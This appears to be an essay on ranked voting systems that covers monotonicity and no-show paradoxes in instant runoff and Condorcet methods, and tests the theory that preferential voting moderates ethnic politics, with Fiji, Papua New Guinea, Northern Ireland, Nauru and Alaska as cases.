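Extra support can also hurt a candidate, even if nobody is trying to manipulate the result. Suppose 6,000 of the Alaskans who ranked only Palin had come to prefer Peltola, and had ranked her first and Palin second. On Clelland's figures, Peltola would have had 81,799 first preferences, Begich 53,810 and Palin 52,973. Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

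This is called an upward monotonicity failure. It would have happened with any number of such converts from 5,164 to 8,407. With fewer, Palin would have stayed ahead of Begich, and with more than 8,408, Peltola would have beaten Begich too. The new support hurts Peltola because it comes from Palin, the opponent she can beat.

In the altered election, Peltola could have won if just 838 of her supporters had ranked Palin first to keep Begich out of the final count. She would have won with the support of a minority, since more voters preferred Begich to her.

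Some voters could also have gained by staying at home, which is called a no-show failure. If 5,400 of those who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,459 to 79,451. Those 5,400 would have got their second choice instead of their last. With these rankings, the two-round system has the same weaknesses, but the 5,400 could skip the first round and still vote for Begich in the second.

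A downward failure is the reverse, in which a losing candidate could have won with less support. In a 2020 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio had 14,119 votes when three candidates remained, Melgar had 11,652 and Nguyen had 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. If 800 voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had put Nguyen above Engardio, Melgar would have been eliminated instead and Engardio would have won by six votes. Engardio would have won this way only if between 798 and 802 of these voters had switched.

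Of the 182 American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune examined, three could have had an upward failure, two could have had a downward failure, and one, Alaska's, could have had a no-show failure. In an earlier study, they found that upward failures were possible in 21 of 1,079 Scottish STV elections, about 2 per cent. These are minimum figures, because their software searches for ballot changes that cause a failure and may miss some. Plassmann and Tideman (2014) simulated 14 rules in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* and found that two Condorcet methods, Black's rule and Nanson's rule, produced most kinds of paradox less often than the others.

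With three candidates, an upward failure under instant runoff is possible only if the winner isn't the Condorcet winner. Extra support for the winner never gives a rival more first preferences, so it can't put the winner last in the first count. A winner who is also the Condorcet winner therefore still reaches the final round and beats either rival there. All three American cases fit this pattern. In Burlington in 2009 and in Alaska, another candidate was the Condorcet winner, and Minneapolis in 2021 had none.

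### Condorcet methods and staying at home

Neither monotonicity failures nor no-show failures can occur under Borda. Moving the winner up a ballot never lowers the winner's score or raises a rival's. Each voter gives more points to a preferred candidate than to a less preferred one, so turning out can't help the less preferred candidate overtake the other.

Copeland's rule, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method are monotonic too, but they still have no-show failures, in which voters get a worse result by turning out than by staying home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has such failures when there are at least four candidates and enough voters.

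1. Under this method, X can't win if Y beats X by more than k votes and loses to nobody by k votes or more. If X did win, k more people could turn out and rank X first and Y second. Y would still beat X and would now beat everyone else, so Y would win. By voting, the newcomers would have replaced their favourite.
2. Take 15 voters, of whom three rank the candidates A, D, B, C; three A, D, C, B; five D, B, C, A; and four B, C, A, D. A beats D by 5 votes and loses to nobody by more than 3, so D can't win. D beats B by 7 and loses to nobody by more than 5, which rules out B. B beats C by 9 and loses to nobody by more than 7, which rules out C. So A must win.
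3. Now four more people vote, and each ranks the candidates C, A, B, D. C beats A by 7 and loses to nobody by more than 5, which rules out A. B beats C by 5 and loses to nobody by more than 3, which rules out C. The winner must be B or D, and the four newcomers like both of them less than A.

With four or more candidates, no voting method can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and also ensure that voters never do better by staying at home. Under minimax, for example, a group of additional voters can change the winner from A to B even though they prefer A. The proof needs no more than 25 voters. With only three candidates, minimax avoids the problem.

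Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method never have monotonicity failures. But Moulin's theorem shows that under all three, some voters can get a better result by staying home, as some could have under instant runoff in Alaska. Fox and Bruyns wrongly list these methods among the rules that can never have such no-show failures.

### Does it matter if nobody can plan it?

Graham-Squire and McCune write that trying to cause a monotonicity or no-show failure "seems like an absurd strategy". The San Francisco example supports this view, since a campaign would have to persuade between 798 and 802 of its supporters to switch, and no campaign could be sure of getting a number in that range.

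Fox and Bruyns reply that ordinary campaigning can cause these failures without anyone planning them. A debate or an endorsement in the last week might have moved 6,000 of Palin's voters to Peltola and made her lose the seat. Peltola may also have had those voters a week earlier and won only because they switched to Palin. The final ballots can't show whether this happened.

This is a good answer to the claim that only deliberate manipulation matters, because a candidate who loses because of new support has the same complaint whether or not anyone intended it. But few elections have the kind of close result that makes this possible. In Alaska, the extra support would have elected Begich, the Condorcet winner, and the more serious fault is that he could lose in the first place.

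The risk also depends on where the support comes from. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, studied campaigns that bring new voters to the polls. In San Francisco, Engardio needed 2,192 more first preferences to win, but 798 more for Nguyen would also have elected Engardio by eliminating Melgar. Nguyen would have won with more than 1,606 extra votes. They find that when polls are uncertain, the only safe plan is to bring in new voters who rank the candidate first. Peltola would still have won if she had gained 6,000 supporters from people who weren't going to vote instead of from Palin's supporters.

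## Do these rules lead politicians to seek wider support?

Candidates can seek lower preferences from people who will always rank someone else first, as well as more first preferences. The political scientist Donald Horowitz based a theory of how to calm ethnic conflict on this possibility. Under plurality, a politician from a large ethnic group can win by frightening its members about everyone else. A politician who needs second preferences from another group risks losing them by attacking that group. Horowitz therefore recommends instant runoff, usually called the alternative vote in writing on the subject. Reilly (2020), in *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, defends this "centripetal" approach and argues that voting across ethnic lines is more common than critics believe.

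Suppose that among 100 voters, an ethnic majority gives 46 votes to one party and 42 to another, and a minority gives its 12 votes to its own party. Instant runoff eliminates the minority's party first. If 9 of its 12 voters prefer the party with 42 votes, that party wins by 51 to 49, so both larger parties have good reason to seek the minority's support.

This works only in a mixed district, though Horowitz expected a minority of 10 to 12 per cent to be enough in Sri Lanka. The majority must also be divided, because if it votes for one party, that party wins at the first count and can ignore everyone else. And some voters must be willing to rank a candidate from the other group.

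A minority can even be too large for its lower preferences to matter. If it has 40 of 100 votes and the majority's two parties have 35 and 25, the party with 25 is eliminated and the minority's ballots never transfer. The minority's party then needs 11 of those 25 votes to win, so it has to seek support across the ethnic line.

Arend Lijphart, another political scientist, recommends almost the opposite. Under his plan, each group elects its own representatives by proportional representation, and their leaders then govern together, with vetoes to protect each group. Critics object that this reduces elections to a count of each ethnic group's members and entrenches the divisions.

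### Moderates in the middle

In *A Neo-Downsian Model of the Alternative Vote*, Fraenkel and Grofman argue that instant runoff can foster moderation only if the moderate position already has at least potential majority support. Two examples in their 2006 paper, *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, illustrate that even this may not be enough. Each district has a hard-line (H) and a moderate (M) candidate from each of two communities, Indian (I) and ethnic Fijian (F). The numbers are percentages of voters.

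| First district | Second district |
|---|---|
| 35: HI, MI, MF, HF | 30: HF, MF, MI, HI |
| 25: MI, HI, MF, HF | 21: MF, HF, MI, HI |
| 30: MF, MI, HF, HI | 34: MI, HI, MF, HF |
| 10: HF, MF, MI, HI | 15: HI, MI, MF, HF |

In both districts, 55 per cent of voters put a moderate first, but instant runoff elects a hard-liner. In the first district, the count eliminates HF and then MI, and HI beats MF by 60 to 40. In the second, it eliminates HI and then MF, and HF beats MI by 51 to 49.

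Both are centre squeezes. A Condorcet method would elect a moderate in each district, MI in the first and MF in the second. The Borda count would elect MI in both, so in the second district it would choose a moderate from the smaller community even though a solid majority of 51 per cent ranks both ethnic Fijian candidates above all the others.

### Fiji, 1999 and 2001

Fiji was the first country to adopt instant runoff for national legislative elections specifically to manage ethnic conflict. Indigenous Fijians made up 52 per cent of the population and Indians 44 per cent. After a coup in 1987, a new constitution had reserved the office of prime minister for ethnic Fijians. A commission that reviewed this constitution heard evidence from Horowitz and Lijphart and proposed instant runoff in ethnically mixed districts.

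The politicians accepted the voting rule but cut the number of mixed "open" seats from 45 to 25. The other 46 seats were for separate ethnic electorates. The politicians also borrowed an idea from Lijphart by entitling any party with a tenth of the seats to a place in the cabinet.

The first election, in May 1999, seemed to support the theory strongly. Two multi-ethnic coalitions competed. The Labour Party, whose support was mainly Indian, won, and its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became Fiji's first Indian prime minister, with a cabinet of mostly ethnic Fijians. Horowitz wrote that the electoral incentives were weak but had "a powerful effect".

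Labour won 37 of the 71 seats, although it had less than 2 per cent of ethnic Fijians' first preferences. Fraenkel and Grofman found that it owed 13 open seats to transfers, and that in eight of these the decisive votes came from its ethnic Fijian allies. The allies had agreed to exchange preferences, but not on land leases or who should be prime minister.

In the other five seats, Labour won on transfers from a hard-line ethnic Fijian party that opposed the new constitution. In two of them, that party had ranked Labour above only the governing party. Those two seats gave Labour its majority. The moderates who had negotiated the constitution lost badly.

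Few voters chose these transfers themselves. The ballot let them tick one party and leave the rest of the ranking to its officials, and 92 per cent did so. In the district of Nadroga, Labour was 141 votes behind when an allied party's candidate was eliminated with 1,667 votes. Labour received 1,651 of those votes and won easily.

Labour's coalition began to split within days, when its ethnic Fijian partners demanded a prime minister from their own community. A year after the government took office, ethnic Fijian extremists led by George Speight overthrew it. Speight won a seat in the 2001 election while in prison, and a new hard-line ethnic Fijian party, the SDL, won the most seats. The SDL took 12 open seats on transfers. In eight of these, its margin of victory came from the transfers of moderate parties, which had often ranked it just above Labour.

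| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate parties' first preferences | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Seats they won, out of 71 | 23 | 3 |
| Seats in proportion to their votes | 35 | 15 |
| Transfers from moderate to hard-line parties | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Transfers from hard-line to moderate parties | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Transfers across ethnic lines | 70.5% | 46.7% |

### Was the voting rule to blame?

The 1999 figures depend heavily on whether Labour counts as a hard-line party. Fraenkel and Grofman classify it as one, although Labour campaigned mainly on living standards and Chaudhry had signed the final constitutional proposal. Most of the transfers from moderates to hard-liners that year crossed ethnic lines, and many went to Labour from its ethnic Fijian allies. If Labour was moderate, these transfers could count as a success for Horowitz's theory. The 2001 result is harder to reconcile with the theory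 because the winners had opposed the constitution.

Horowitz blamed Fiji's departures from his design. He had already complained before the 1999 election that the open seats were too few and not mixed enough. Fraenkel and Grofman reply that the smaller community had at least 15 per cent of the voters in all but two of the 25 open districts, and that many votes crossed ethnic lines. The argument continued in Horowitz (2004), *The alternative vote and interethnic moderation*, and in Fraenkel and Grofman (2007), *The Merits of Neo-Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote*, which accuses Horowitz of retreating from his earlier claims and greatly exaggerating the worldwide evidence.

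Instant runoff is harder to blame for the coup. The 1987 coup also followed the election of a party with largely Indo-Fijian support, and Fiji did not yet use instant runoff (Arms 2006, *The failure of the alternative vote system*). A Labour victory under any voting rule might have led to a coup. Ramesh (2015), in *Fiji's Electoral Strategies*, blames the failure to reconcile communal and reformist positions under the 1997 constitution. After another coup in 2006, Fiji moved to proportional representation.

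Arms, like Fraenkel and Grofman, thinks a proportional system would have suited Fiji better. It would have given the moderates more seats in both elections if people had voted the same way. But the moderates' vote fell by more than half after the coup, and allocating seats differently would not have reversed that.

Fiji's power-sharing rule did little better, so Fiji also fits Lijphart's argument poorly. Chaudhry's government left out the party that had won 38 per cent of the ethnic Fijian vote. After 2001, the SDL resisted sharing power with Labour, even though the courts upheld Labour's claim, and the SDL eventually offered Labour only token ministries.

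### Three other tests

Papua New Guinea has hundreds of language groups, none close to a majority. It used instant runoff under Australian administration, changed to plurality around independence in 1975, and later adopted limited preferential voting, in which each voter ranks three candidates. Reilly argues that candidates often campaigned outside their own clans for second preferences under instant runoff, and that they had much less reason to do so under plurality.

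This before-and-after comparison supports the theory, but independence also raised the stakes of elections by giving local politicians control of much more public money. Fraenkel and Grofman think the country's problem differs from Fiji's because its own loyalties are so fragmented that plurality winners often had very little support. Limited preferential voting can widen that support a little, but with dozens of candidates, many ballots run out of preferences before the count ends. It doesn't guarantee peaceful campaigns, since widespread violence accompanied the 2022 election.

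Northern Ireland combines STV with power-sharing. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, must govern together. At the first election, the two more moderate parties, the Ulster Unionists and the SDLP, won 52 of the 108 seats. By 2003, the more hard-line Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin had overtaken them under the same voting system, but in 2007 these two parties formed a government together.

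STV gives candidates less incentive than instant runoff to seek votes from the other community, as Horowitz himself says, because they can win with far less than half the vote, about a sixth in a five-seat district. The parties' later willingness to share power probably owes more to the agreement than to STV, since under the agreement neither side could lead the government without the other.

Northern Ireland also used STV in 1973, and the power-sharing government that followed collapsed after five months under pressure from a strike by unionist workers. Joint government under the same voting rule has therefore failed quickly in one period and lasted longer, with frequent interruptions, in another.

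Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, elects its parliament with a variant of the Borda count. A first preference is worth 1 point, a second ½, a third ⅓ and so on. With five candidates, moving from last to second on a ballot gains a candidate 0.3 points, while moving from second to first gains 0.5. The ordinary Borda count gives three points for the first move and only one for the second. Candidates in Nauru therefore have less reason to seek middle rankings than they would under the ordinary Borda count. Nauru also has few lasting parties and no division like Fiji's, so its elections don't test Emerson's claim that a points system would make hostile communities seek each other's support.

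### Alaska

In November 2026, Alaskans rejected a proposal to abolish their election system by 54 to 46 per cent, according to Huang (2026), *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, published by FairVote. A similar proposal failed in 2024 by only 743 votes out of more than 321,000. The 2026 vote was about more than instant runoff, because repeal would also have brought back party primaries and removed rules on disclosing political donors (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

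That year's campaign for governor gives some idea of how politicians have adapted. In 2022 Palin had encouraged her supporters to rank only her, but this time leading Republicans asked voters to "rank the red", and two of the party's candidates campaigned together on this message. More than 67 per cent of those who put a Republican first also ranked a second choice. Only 25 per cent of those who put the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins first did so, and he won with 51 per cent of first preferences.

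Rival candidates cooperated, as the theory predicts, but they belonged to the same party. About 7 per cent of the two Republicans' voters ranked Kreiss-Tomkins above Bernadette Wilson, the leading Republican. Some voters crossed party lines, but we can't tell from this figure whether anyone had campaigned for them to do so.

Campaigns can also try to split an opponent's vote. In the Senate race, Peltola's Republican opponent, Dan Sullivan, faced another candidate of the same name. The *New York Times* reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the Republican, according to Percival, but Peltola denied any knowledge of it. Instant runoff should make this tactic less useful, because votes for a minor candidate can transfer. No transfers were needed in this race because Peltola won 50.14 per cent of first preferences, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska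 Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

Supporters of the system point out that coalitions of Republicans, Democrats and independents have led the legislature since the reform. Republican Cathy Giessel headed the Senate's multi-party majority and backed ranked choice voting in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Alaska voters save ranked choice voting*. She lost her party's primary in 2020 but won her seat back in 2022 with help from voters who had ranked a Democrat first and her lower down.

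Giessel's return is a good example of what Horowitz had in mind, but the ranked ballot was only part of the reason for it. Alaska had also replaced party primaries with an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election, so Republican primary voters could no longer remove her by themselves. And Alaska was already unusual in having a cross-party coalition lead its House from 2017, five years before the first ranked ballot. The reform therefore didn't create such coalitions, though it may have made them easier to sustain.

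Comparisons between American cities have a similar weakness. If voters in cities with instant runoff describe their campaigns as more civil, the rule may be the reason, but places with friendlier politics may also be more willing to adopt instant runoff. Surveying voters before and after the change, both in those cities and in similar ones that kept their old rule, would give much better evidence than a single comparison. Similarly, legislators' voting records may change because the primary changed or because different people stood.

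### Condorcet methods have hardly been tried

No country elects its president or parliament by a Condorcet method, and Copeland's rule has almost never been used in modern public elections. Claims that these methods would produce more moderate campaigns therefore rest on theory and simulation.

Theory supports both answers. In the first of the two districts above, MI beats HI by 65 to 35, and 40 of those 65 come from voters who put an ethnic Fijian first. A Condorcet method gives MI a strong reason to keep those voters' support, whereas instant runoff eliminates MI before their support can count.

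But HI would also have a reason to ask supporters to rank nobody else. If all 35 per cent did so, MF would beat MI by 40 to 25, MI would beat HI, and HI would beat MF, which is a cycle. Minimax would still elect MI, but Copeland's rule would leave the three tied, so HI might win on the tie-break. Under instant runoff, HI would gain nothing from this.
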